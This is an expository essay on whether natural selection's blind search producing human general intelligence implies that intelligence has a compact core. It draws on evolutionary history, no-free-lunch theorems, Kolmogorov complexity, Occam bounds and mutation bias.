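# Evolution as a blind search that produced general human intelligence, and what it implies about the structure of intelligence

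## The argument from blind evolution to general intelligence

Humans can learn to solve equations, fly aircraft, draft contracts and play chess with brains that evolved among people who gathered plants, hunted, made stone tools and depended on one another's help. This capacity to learn and solve problems in many domains, including ones for which no specific instinct evolved, is commonly called general intelligence. Natural selection produced it without foresight or understanding. Biologists, psychologists and AI researchers have tried to draw conclusions about the nature of intelligence from this history. Some conclude that many tasks share a structure that one learner can exploit, and that intelligence has a compact core. Others see intelligence as a large collection of specialised parts, or attribute it mostly to culture.

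### A search that is blind but not random

An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a long sequence of four kinds of chemical unit. It influences how the body and brain grow, and parents pass copies of it to their offspring, which is why children tend to resemble them. The copying is imperfect, and a change in the sequence is called a mutation. Most mutations have no noticeable effect or do harm, but occasionally one alters the body or brain in a way that leads its carriers to leave more surviving offspring. That mutation then becomes more common in the next generation simply because more of that generation descends from carriers, a process called natural selection.

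Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, give a deliberately crude illustration in which one ancestor has neural circuits that make dung smell sweet and another has circuits that make it repellent. The dung-eater catches more diseases, has less energy for finding food and mates, and leaves fewer children. The children mostly have circuits like their parents', so over the generations the dung-eaters disappear, without anyone working out that dung carries disease.

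Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose that carriers of a variant leave 1 + *s* surviving offspring for every one that other individuals leave. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers after *t* generations is the starting ratio multiplied by (1 + *s*)^*t*. With an advantage of one per cent and a starting ratio of one to 10,000, the ratio grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations, and roughly two individuals in three then carry the variant. (The model leaves out luck, which often removes a new variant while only a few individuals have it.)

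A blind search is a process that finds solutions by varying candidates and keeping the better ones, without foresight or understanding. Natural selection is one. Mutations do not arise because they would be useful, and selection does not favor a variant today because it would be valuable in 10,000 years. But the process is far from random, because which variants spread depends on what they do. If a row of twenty switches has one correct setting, finding it by resetting all of them at random takes about a million tries on average. If every correct switch brings a small benefit, flipping them one at a time and keeping the improvements takes at most twenty. This speedup depends entirely on the benefits of partial solutions. When only the complete solution brings any benefit, a blind search has very little to guide it.

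Cosmides and Tooby argue that selection can design circuits only for "adaptive problems", which they define as problems that kept recurring in a species' history and whose solution affected reproduction, however indirectly. Algebra is not one, because it did not keep recurring in our species' evolutionary history and solving it did not affect reproduction.

### Wallace's objection and the replies

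Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, pressed this difficulty hardest. In March 1869 he warned Darwin by letter that a forthcoming article in the *Quarterly Review* contained some remarks on man that expressed "a deep conviction". Darwin wrote on 27 March that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". After reading the article, Darwin praised nearly all of it in a letter of 14 April, but wrote "I differ grievously from you". He saw no need for any additional cause to explain human beings.

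Wallace made the full argument a year later in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), which combined a claim about brains with a claim about selection. The first was that human brains are larger and more capable than a foraging life requires. Wallace put the average brain sizes of apes, "savages" and "civilized man" in the proportion 10 to 26 to 32. Citing Francis Galton, he noted that the best Cambridge mathematics students often scored more than thirty times the marks of those at the bottom of the honours list. He guessed that the gap between a good mathematician and someone whose people count only to three or five was more than a thousand to one, though their brains might differ in size by no more than 6 to 5. He concluded that the forager already has a brain that could do mathematics with training, "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor".

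Wallace's claim about selection was that it makes a creature only good enough to outlast its competitors and cannot prepare an organ for later use. From the two claims, he inferred that "a superior intelligence" had guided human development, much as breeders had guided that of the dray-horse. He allowed that this explanation might be wrong and that some deeper, unknown law might be at work instead.

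Wallace's ranking of peoples was Victorian racism, and his belief that foragers use hardly more mind than wolves or foxes was false. His puzzle does not depend on either, because people from any society can learn mathematics, even though it did not exist for nearly all of the species' history.

Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), went after the claim about brains. Even in the "rudest state", he wrote, humans are the most dominant animal that has ever lived. They make weapons, traps and rafts, and they discovered fire, which turns stringy or poisonous roots into food. All of this comes from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so those faculties paid their way from the start. Darwin also quoted the American philosopher Chauncey Wright, who suggested that the smallest proficiency in language might take more brain power than the greatest proficiency in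 anything else. If Wright was right, a brain that can manage conversation has already met the largest cost, and the supposed surplus is much smaller than it looks. (Wright offered this as a possibility and had no measurements.)

Elsewhere in the book Darwin also weakened his claim about selection. He conceded that he had perhaps credited it with too much in earlier editions of the *Origin of Species*, and that organisms probably have features that were never useful to them. A change in one part often brings unexpected changes in others, and a talent for geometry could be a by-product of such a change. Darwin did not explain why a brain that is good at traps should also be good at geometry, when it might just as well have been good only at traps.

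Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, tries to fill that gap with two hypotheses. One concerns what intelligence was for. Almost everything an animal eats is part of some other organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Humans can get past those defences within a lifetime by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating, while the organisms they eat can evolve new defences only over many generations. Pinker calls this the cognitive niche, a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. His best example is a Yanomamö armadillo hunt described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters find an active burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke from burning pieces of an old termite nest, and seal the other exits where smoke comes out. After digging several holes without success, one of them feeds a knotted vine down the tunnel and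 twirls it while the others listen for the knot through the ground. They mark the spot, lay the vine along the surface to measure the distance, and dig down to the animal.

The other hypothesis is that people can apply this reasoning to abstract subjects, an ability Pinker calls metaphorical abstraction. English speakers say that a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, a traffic light goes from green to red and an inheritance goes to Fred. An object that has moved from X to Y is now at Y and was not there before, and the same inference works for ownership. Likewise, a person who can think "if A had not pushed it, B would still be there" can use the same pattern to reason about causes in general. Pinker regards a variable with a value, and a cause that changes that value, as the basic elements of scientific thought.

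Pinker cites errors that small children cannot have copied from adults, such as asking for "any reading behind the dinner", and experiments which found that spatial reasoning interferes with thinking about time and possession. This is decent evidence that the domains overlap in the mind, but weaker evidence that the overlap makes science possible. He also insists that science does not come easily. Untrained people's intuitive physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus, and in most times and places exact arithmetic has consisted of "one", "two" and "many". So the surplus that Wallace saw is real, but people need a great deal of schooling to use it.

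### The modern argument in steps

Recent versions of the argument drop the guiding intelligence and treat Wallace's surplus as evidence about the tasks themselves. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Natural selection shaped the brains of human ancestors through their success at ancestral tasks such as foraging, toolmaking and dealing with other people.
2. People with brains of the same inherited design later mastered tasks that no ancestor had faced, such as algebra and spaceflight.
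3. Too little time passed for selection to build new genetic machinery for each new task.
4. So some capacity that evolved for the ancestral tasks also does the new ones.
5. So the ancestral tasks and the new ones share structure, which that capacity exploits.

Few people dispute the claims about ancestral tasks and later achievements. The claim that there was too little time for new mental organs to evolve is also fairly secure. Farming began about 400 generations ago. Over that span, a variant with a one per cent advantage becomes about fifty times more common relative to its rivals, which takes it from one person in 10,000 to about one in 200. Variants with larger advantages did spread in that time, such as the one that lets adults digest milk. But that was a single change to digestion, whereas a new mental organ would presumably need many changes that work together. The case is especially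 strong for spaceflight, because the engineers who put people on the Moon were the grandchildren of people who grew up before the aeroplane. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) notes that spaceflight did not first require many generations of selection against the least successful rocket engineers.

The inference to reuse is sound, but "some capacity" could mean one faculty or thirty. Culture may also explain much of human success at new tasks, since each generation adds a little to what the last one knew. And many of the new tasks are human inventions. Over the centuries people kept the notations, games and legal forms that human minds could handle and dropped the rest, so the brain is suited to algebra partly because people developed algebra in forms they could handle. The motion of the planets is a better test case because people didn't design it.

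### What "shared structure" can mean

Most of the confusion sits in the conclusion. "The tasks share structure" can stand for any of these claims:

- **The world is regular.** Patterns recur across problems, so a method that exploits such a pattern works on more than one of them.
- **The learner has a short specification.** A brief description, in a genome or a computer program, is enough to produce something that can learn all these tasks.
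- **One method does the work.** When a person does algebra and when the same person tracks an animal, the same procedure is running.

People who call intelligence "compact" sometimes mean that it has a short specification and sometimes that it is a single method, and it is easy to argue for one and then assume the other. A few cases show that none of the three claims entails either of the others.

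Bees and beavers build under the same gravity and geometry, but each species follows its own inherited routine instead of a common method that exploits those regularities. A burglar who opens locks by trying every combination uses one method for every lock, and his instructions fit on one line, but he relies on no pattern in the combinations. A translator who looks up words and applies the grammar can use the same method for contracts, recipes and love letters because the texts share the structure of the language, but the method requires a long dictionary.

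A short specification can produce many different methods. Natural selection takes only a few sentences to describe, but its products include eyes, kidneys and wings, which work in completely different ways. Similarly, a short learning rule might produce one set of circuits for faces, another for grammar and a third for chess. Whether this counts as one method or many depends on whether one is looking at the rule or at the skills it produces, and a lot of disagreement about compactness arises because people are looking at different levels.

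Blind search is slow, but general intelligence is interesting because it finds answers quickly and from limited experience. Finding them quickly is much harder if the world has no regularities. How much regularity a fast general learner needs is a mathematical question that the history of human evolution cannot settle.

### Where the main positions stand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk since the early 2000s, begins by describing the generality that needs explaining. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb inside it. In his view, human brains have some set of factors, absent from chimpanzee brains, that together make human cognition "significantly more generally applicable" than chimpanzee cognition. He does not claim that humans are perfectly general. People learn to walk far more easily than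 they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively the simpler problem. He also distinguishes breadth from level of performance, so a mind could in principle be weaker than a human one and still be general. This definition does not favor any of the three claims above.

Soares, who like Yudkowsky works on the risks of advanced AI, claims that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and that those lessons are "underwritten by a simple logical structure". He compares this structure to arithmetic, whose few laws explain countless facts about sharing out bags of apples. He describes good thinking as an attractor, a place where learners end up from many different starting points, and he thinks this is why selection could "stumble into" general intelligence without foresight. Soares presents this as a summary of his view and does not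 argue for it at length. The arithmetic comparison also supports it less than it might seem to, because an abacus, a pocket calculator and a schoolchild all follow the laws of arithmetic but get their answers by different means. He also grants that humans have moved only part of the way into the attractor, which makes them an imperfect guide to its end point.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and offers the human brain as proof that it exists. He describes the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, as more or less "a uniform randomly-initialized learning algorithm", with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. Even if that is wrong, he argues, the description of whatever algorithm the whole brain runs has to fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans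 from chimpanzees. Yet "our one brain design, without modification, was able to invent farming and science", as well as computers and rockets, none of which has any obvious connection to life on the savannah.

The arguments from the cortex and from the genome support different conclusions. A uniform cortex would be evidence for a single method, at least at the level of the learning rule. But that premise is easier to dispute, because it depends on how alike the cortical units are and on how much of human ability comes from the rest of the brain. The argument from the genome is safer, but it shows only that the specification is short, and a small genome could still describe a rule that grows hundreds of different specialised circuits.

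Byrnes uses the argument to support a forecast that someone will find a learning algorithm very different from today's language models and far more efficient. This requires the core of intelligence to be findable as well as simple, and something simple can still be hard to find. Byrnes himself observes that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took enormous labour to discover.

Online debate about AI has named two positions on the methods behind general intelligence. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient problem-solving methods work across all or most of the domains people meet and are not assemblies of narrower methods. The ensemble hypothesis is that general methods of this kind either don't exist or are hopelessly slow, and that a general intelligence works by combining, selecting or generating many narrow methods. The two seem to differ over transfer. If one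 method does everything, improving it should improve performance in every domain, whereas an ensemble has to improve domain by domain.

The results of this test are hard to interpret. Chess skill consists largely of knowing particular arrangements of pieces, which doesn't help at Go even if a single learning method acquired both skills. Poor transfer between skills is therefore compatible with the compact hypothesis. A learner that develops new narrow methods as it needs them counts as an ensemble, but an improvement in how it develops them would help it in every new domain. Only an ensemble with a fixed set of methods is clearly different, because it would fail at any task too far from the ones those methods already cover.

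Cosmides and Tooby are the best-known defenders of the view that the mind is a heterogeneous collection of specialised circuits, each shaped by an adaptive problem such as recognising faces, choosing food or detecting threats. They follow William James, who thought that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, contrary to the usual view that they have fewer. They reject the idea that evolution supplied only a handful of general-purpose mechanisms such as "learning" and "reason", and were still arguing against it in Tooby and Cosmides (2015). *Massively modular minds* defines the strongest form of the view, on which the mind consists "largely or perhaps even entirely" of innate special-purpose mechanisms. A popular comparison is to a Swiss Army knife, and the economist Robin Hanson similarly pictures the mind as a toolbox. Critics prefer to compare the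 mind to the human hand, a single implement that can poke, prod, pull and push, as Scientific American reports in *Human cognition is more than a legacy of our Paleolithic past*.

Cosmides and Tooby regard people's ability to learn mathematics and drive cars as a by-product of circuits that evolved for other things. This is in tension with the main argument for having so many circuits. As Buller (2000) summarises that argument, avoiding predators and finding mates call for such different behaviour that a solution to one could not have transferred to the other, so each problem selected for its own mechanism. But if solutions transfer so badly between ancestral problems, it is odd that they should transfer to algebra. The best reply is probably that algebra did not have to be done as well. A forager had to spot predators fast and nearly every time, which favoured a dedicated circuit, while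 survival did not depend on solving quadratic equations, so a slow and clumsy combination of borrowed circuits was good enough. This fits Pinker's point about how unnatural science is. In later work, Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker also attributed an "improvisational" intelligence to humans in addition to the dedicated kind, which concedes a fair amount to the case for general intelligence.

Yudkowsky objects that the number of possible new tasks grows explosively as their elements combine, so no set of circuits for particular subjects could account for the range of things humans learn. He agrees that the brain has specialised parts, but he thinks the important ones are specialised for functions such as memory and forming categories, just as the heart is specialised for pumping blood and not for running down prey. His objection is strong against a fixed set of circuits that each work alone. It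 is weaker against circuits that can work together, since even ten of them allow 1,023 combinations, though someone would still have to explain how the brain finds the useful ones.

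## When a general problem-solver is mathematically possible

A brain that finds useful combinations of circuits faster than chance must exploit some regularity in the problems it meets. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search in general. In their setting, each candidate on a finite list has a score, which a searcher can learn only by trying that candidate. A search method is any rule for choosing the next untried candidate from the scores found so far, and a problem is one way of assigning scores to all the candidates. If every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average. In symbols, where *f* is a problem, *a* a method and *d* a list of scores found in *m* tries, the sum over all *f* of P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the same for every *a*. For example, averaged over all possible landscapes, a climber who looks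 for the highest point by stepping downhill does as well as one who steps uphill.

The smallest interesting case has three candidates, A, B and C, each scoring 0 or 1, which makes eight possible problems, few enough to list in a table. The goal is to find a 1. One method tries A, B and C in that order. An adaptive method also starts with A, but then tries B if A scored 1 and C if A scored 0.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed order: scores found | First 1 on try | Adaptive order: scores found | First 1 on try |
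|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Both methods find a 1 on the first try in four problems, on the second in two and on the third in one. The adaptive method is one try faster when only C scores 1 and one try slower when only B does. Every other search order gives the same counts, because whatever scores a searcher has seen so far, each untried candidate scores 1 in half of the problems that still fit and 0 in the other half. After two 1s, for example, two problems still fit, one in which the last candidate scores 1 and one in which it scores 0.

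Now suppose that scores never fall from A to C, which leaves only the problems 000, 001, 011 and 111. Someone who starts at C finds a 1 immediately in three of the four problems, while someone who starts at A does so in only one.

The theorem doesn't need a uniform mix of problems. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint had proved. All methods tie if and only if problems that contain the same scores in different places are equally probable. In the small case, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally probable, and so must 011, 101 and 110, but 000 and 111 can have any probability. A world full of 1s is therefore easier for every method, but it doesn't reward skill in searching. One method can beat another only if there is some regularity in where the good answers are.

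People solve equations and steer spacecraft far faster than they could by trying random symbols or random thrusts, so the tasks they meet are not a uniform sample of all possible tasks. This part of the argument from evolution is solid, but it shows only that the world is regular. Wolpert and Macready warn that structure alone is no reason to prefer one method over another. A method has to be "aligned" with the problems, and something has to produce that alignment. In humans, natural selection and learning within a lifetime did. The theorem is equally compatible with an alignment that consists of one general method or many specialized ones.

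### Simplicity as a shared regularity

David Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning from examples. If every way of labeling a set of cases yes or no is equally likely, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right on average. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that this assumption is far from true of real problems, because real data have short descriptions.

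Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low Kolmogorov complexity, since a one-line program prints them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs a program about as long as the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of binary digits has a description at least 20 digits shorter than the string. So the no-free-lunch theorems average over problems that almost all lack any pattern.

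Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on real datasets and used them to compress the labels, counting the length of the network's own description as part of the compressed size. On most of the datasets, the compressed size was well below the raw size of the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels. They also took tables of data on advertising clicks, airline delays and other subjects, turned each column into a pixel, and trained image-recognition networks on them. These networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. The tables contain no such patterns, yet the networks predicted the labels well. A general preference for simple answers accounted for most of their performance.

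This preference is an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. It is present before any learning. Even with random internal settings, GPT-2, an early language model, produced repetitive sequences far more often than would happen by chance. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real learning systems, and that real datasets share structure "to a surprising extent".

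People collect a dataset because they expect to predict something from it, so I think these datasets provide little evidence about patterns nobody has noticed.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simplicity into a complete method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It takes every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and predicts whatever the weighted majority predicts. After 010101, both "repeat 01 forever" and "print 010101, then only 1s" still fit, but if the second program is ten bits longer, it gets about a thousandth of the first one's weight. The method quickly learns to predict any sequence that a computer program can generate. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, take it as proof that general learning is possible, "assuming only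 some structure in the environment" and without specifying which. It is a single method with a short description, so it is compact in both senses. But nobody can carry it out, because no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce their next digit.

Simple patterns also help search much less than they help prediction. The correct setting of the twenty switches described earlier takes only 20 bits to write down, which makes the problem very simple by this measure. But if only the complete setting brings any benefit, a searcher who never repeats a try still needs about half a million tries on average. Everitt and colleagues proved that problems like this one make the expected number of tries grow in proportion to the number of candidates, even when simple problems are much more common than complex ones. They caution against too much pessimism because the proportion may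 be tiny. Because simple patterns help search so little, natural selection also needed partial solutions to bring benefits.

### Baum's argument

The computer scientist Eric Baum applied this reasoning to evolution in *What is Thought?* (2004), which treats the genome as a program and the lives of countless ancestors as the data it had to fit. On his account, a program much shorter than the data can fit it only by capturing the structure of the world. The program can't be a list of separate answers, so it has to reuse the same pieces of code. Baum thinks the pieces that can be reused so much are the ones that correspond to something real, such as space or causality. People can then apply them metaphorically to new subjects, much as Pinker suggests.

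Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, uses the growth of a limb to illustrate such economy. Where an engineer might draw up separate plans for the bones, muscles, nerves and blood vessels, an embryo grows the bones first from a concise specification. Muscle cells attach to whatever bones they encounter, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels grow towards cells that lack oxygen. A mutation that lengthens a bone therefore doesn't require matching mutations in everything else. Baum believes that the genome specifies the mind in the same way, by supplying enough initial structure for a series of searches to build the rest.

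Baum locates the compact program in the DNA rather than the brain, and he expects the mind it builds to contain many ingenious modules. He also attributes most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence to further modules that people pass on through speech. His theory combines a short specification with many methods, so anyone who cites him for the view that intelligence is a single method has misread him.

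In a review of Baum's *What Is Thought?*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Aarre Laakso was not persuaded that compression amounts to understanding. He points out that WinZip compresses files, yet nobody thinks it understands what they are about. Baum could reply that WinZip compresses too little, but Laakso sees no reason why a better WinZip would understand anything, and finds none in the book. This is a fair objection about meaning, but the argument from evolution needs only the weaker claim, for which there is a proof, that a short program that has worked on many past cases will also work on new ones.

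### The Occam bound

Occam's razor is the maxim that, of two explanations that fit the facts, the simpler is preferable. Learning theory has a version with numbers in it. Suppose a hypothesis takes *L* bits to write down and gives the right answer in all of *m* independent test cases. Then, except with probability *d*, its error rate on further cases of the same kind is at most

(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*

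A hypothesis with an error rate above *e* passes one test with probability below 1 − *e*, so it passes all *m* with probability below (1 − *e*)^*m*, which is at most exp(−*em*). There are at most 2^*L* hypotheses of *L* bits, so the chance that at least one with an error rate above *e* passes every test is at most 2^*L* × exp(−*em*). Setting this bound equal to *d* and solving for *e* gives the formula.

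With a million bits, 100 million cases and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the error rate is at most about 0.7 per cent. With only 500,000 cases, the formula gives 139 per cent, which guarantees nothing, because a million bits are enough to list the answers to 500,000 yes-or-no questions without capturing any pattern. Since no living thing gets everything right, a more general bound, which Goldblum and colleagues use, allows for mistakes in the test cases. With a million bits and 100 million cases, it lets the error rate on new cases exceed the observed one by up to about six percentage points.

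The proof makes no assumption about how anyone found the hypothesis, so the same guarantee holds whether the hypothesis came from a blind search or a scientist's reasoning. That is why the bound seems to suit Baum's argument. But the guarantee covers only further cases of the same kind. A genome that did well on a very large sample of foraging problems should do well on more foraging problems. To extend this to algebra, Baum needs his additional claim that the reusable pieces of code correspond to real features of the world, and the bound doesn't prove that claim.

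Natural selection doesn't meet the bound's conditions either. The bound requires independent cases, but many animals face the same events. A drought that strikes a million antelopes is closer to one test than to a million. If the 100 million cases in the example came in batches of 1,000 near-copies, there would be only about 100,000 separate tests, and the formula would give almost 700 per cent. Animals also influence which problems they meet, by moving to new places or digging burrows, and their predators and prey evolve in response to them. No single genome has passed all the tests, since ancestors with different genomes passed most of them. Those ancestors passed by leaving offspring, which depends on luck as well as good judgement.

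Baum cites an estimate that evolution has produced some 10^44 creatures, so the number of distinct tests could be large even if many creatures repeated the same ones. Most of them were presumably microbes, though, whose lives didn't test brains. The Occam bound explains how a blind search could produce something that generalises, but we can't use it to calculate how well human brains should generalise, because nobody knows the effective number of tests.

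### Why powerful predictors can't all be simple

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved a limit on how well a simple program can match Solomonoff induction, which is elegant but impossible to run. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. He shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given Kolmogorov complexity must have roughly that complexity itself.

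The proof pairs any predictor with a second program that runs it and always outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and only a complex one can cover all sequences up to a high level of complexity. Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much, because the second program can always output the digit that the predictor is less likely to output.

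Legg's paper also contains a result that supports the idea of a compact core of intelligence. One small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the *n*th digit in fewer than 2^*n* steps once *n* is large enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps each and uses one that matches the data so far. The sequences that require complex predictors must therefore be extremely slow to compute. For the hundredth digit, a machine that does a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to run 2^100 steps. An animal is unlikely to meet many patterns that slow to compute, so Legg's theorem is a weak objection to a short learning rule for the actual world.

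However, the small predictor is too slow to be useful in practice, because at the hundredth digit it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. It takes this long because it has hardly any built-in knowledge to guide its search. A learner that has to react before a leopard reaches it must already have some idea of which patterns to try first, either from its genes or from earlier experience.

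### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For example, chess is simpler than counting in a language that has a one-letter command for the rules of chess. This dependence is limited, because a program in one general-purpose language will run in another if one adds a translator, so the two measures can differ by at most the translator's length. That difference hardly matters for very long data, but it might for a genome or a brain. If a million-bit hypothesis needs a million-bit translator, its length doubles, and the guarantee in the earlier example weakens from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. With fewer test cases, the guarantee could disappear.

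Bennett (2025) extends the objection in the doctoral thesis *How to Build Conscious Machines*. Simplicity is a property of how a rule is written, whereas generalisation depends on what the rule does. Bennett argues that every rule for acting can be written equally simply in some language, so a preference for simple rules shouldn't work, though in practice it does. His explanation is that a physical system has room for only a finite number of forms, and that processes such as natural selection give the simple forms to the rules that constrain behaviour least and so apply most widely. In his experiments, the least constraining rule generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the simplest one.

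The Occam bound still holds despite this objection if someone fixes the language before looking at the data. Otherwise it would be easy to invent a language in which a single letter stands for the full list of right answers. But the bound is useful only if the language gives short descriptions to rules that work, and such a language already contains a good deal of knowledge about the world. In biology, the corresponding language is the machinery by which cells turn genes into bodies and brains, and evolution shaped that too. Anyone who says that the human mind has a short specification should therefore add that it is short relative to this machinery.

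Goldblum and colleagues mention an image-recognition model, close to the best of its time, whose design fits in 280 characters of code. That code relies on PyTorch, a vastly longer software library. It also specifies only the design, and the model can't recognise anything until training has set its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The largest version of the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The training procedure may be short, but the parameters hold what the model has learned from its training text about spelling, French, cookery and everything else, and no known short program would replace them. Similarly, the genome could briefly specify a child's ability to learn a language, but the child would still have to learn tens of thousands of words.

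## How natural selection can favour general solutions

A short specification for a general learner is useful to a species only if a blind search can find it, and natural selection acts only on what has already happened. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, contrasts a nervous system that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises what all snakes have in common. In a valley where rattlesnakes are the only snakes, animals with either nervous system survive equally well. The difference matters only when another kind of snake arrives, and by then every animal in the valley may recognise only rattlesnakes.

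So something has to favour general solutions before anyone needs them. Biologists and psychologists have several ideas about what it could be, and these suggest rather different pictures of intelligence.

### Mutation reaches simple forms more often

Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, but some of their results are still more likely than others. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains why with an analogy to monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random has to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row to produce "01" repeated 500 times. If the monkey types into a computer that runs whatever it types, 21 correct keys are enough, because a program of that length can print the same string. With a 50-key keyboard, the string is about 50^979 times more likely to come from the computer than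 from the typewriter.

Genes resemble the program more than the printout, since they influence how a body grows instead of listing its parts. A form that repeats one part many times needs few instructions. The rest of the genome can then vary freely, so a great many different genomes produce that form. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that a random genome produces a form *p* is at most

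2^(−*aK*(*p*) − *b*)

where *K*(*p*) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of *p*, and *a* and *b* are constants for the kind of organism or molecule in question. If *a* is 1, every extra bit of description halves this upper limit.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where square tiles, which stood for proteins, stuck together to form larger shapes. They made every shape of 16 tiles equally fit, so selection did not favour any of them over the others. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 such shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. Real proteins also join into larger complexes, and a catalogue of 34,287 protein structures contained a similar excess of symmetrical ones.

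The evidence from RNA is stronger because natural RNAs can be compared directly with random sequences. RNA is a chain molecule that folds back on itself, and a chain of 30 units can fold in about three million ways. A database of natural RNAs contained only 17,603 of these folds, mostly simple ones. Folds that were common in the database also tended to be common among random sequences, with a correlation of 0.71. This is striking because natural RNAs have been through billions of years of selection.

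A fitter variant does not necessarily win, because selection can't favour a variant that has not yet appeared. Schaper and Louis call this effect *The arrival of the frequent* (2014). Suppose variant A raises fitness by 1 per cent and variant B by 10 per cent. In the standard approximation, a single new carrier of A leaves a lasting line of descendants about 2 per cent of the time, and a carrier of B about 18 per cent. If mutation produces A a thousand times as often as B, A will establish itself first in about 99 cases out of 100. B can still replace A later, but only if mutation produces it.

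When two circuits are equally successful, the Occam bound gives the simpler one a better guarantee on new cases of the same kind. If mutation also produces the simpler circuit more often, a blind search will tend to end up with the one that generalises.

That argument takes a large step from the shapes of molecules to rules of behaviour. The simplest behaviour is to do the same thing whatever happens, so selection still has to remove simple rules that don't work. Johnston and colleagues also warn that the bias may be weak in complex traits affected by many genes, which presumably include intelligence. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* extends the finding to "biomorphs", branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program grows from a few artificial genes, but says that evidence from real embryos will be harder to get. Johnston's group accept in their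 *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that whether the bias affects brains is an open question. They predict that if it does, early brains had simpler structures than later ones, and random mutations should usually make a brain simpler.

### Selection as a form of learning

Natural selection also resembles learning, and in one respect the match is exact. If a variant has a share *p* of the population and its carriers leave *w* offspring each, its share in the next generation is *pw* divided by the population's average number of offspring. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, has the same form. In Bayes' rule, *p* is the probability of a hypothesis before some new evidence, *w* is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the divisor is the average of *w* over all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. A variant with a 10 per cent share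 whose carriers leave 1.5 offspring for every one that others leave rises to 14.3 per cent in the next generation. A hypothesis with a probability of 10 per cent also rises to 14.3 per cent if it made the evidence 1.5 times as likely as its rivals did. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* uses this equivalence to build a theory of how life became more complex.

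The equivalence does not solve the problem of the snakes. Under Bayes' rule, hypotheses that explain the past equally well keep the same relative odds, just as variants that leave the same number of offspring keep the same relative frequencies. A Bayesian who prefers general hypotheses has to build that preference into the starting probabilities. In evolution, the counterpart of those probabilities is how often each variant arises, which past selection can change.

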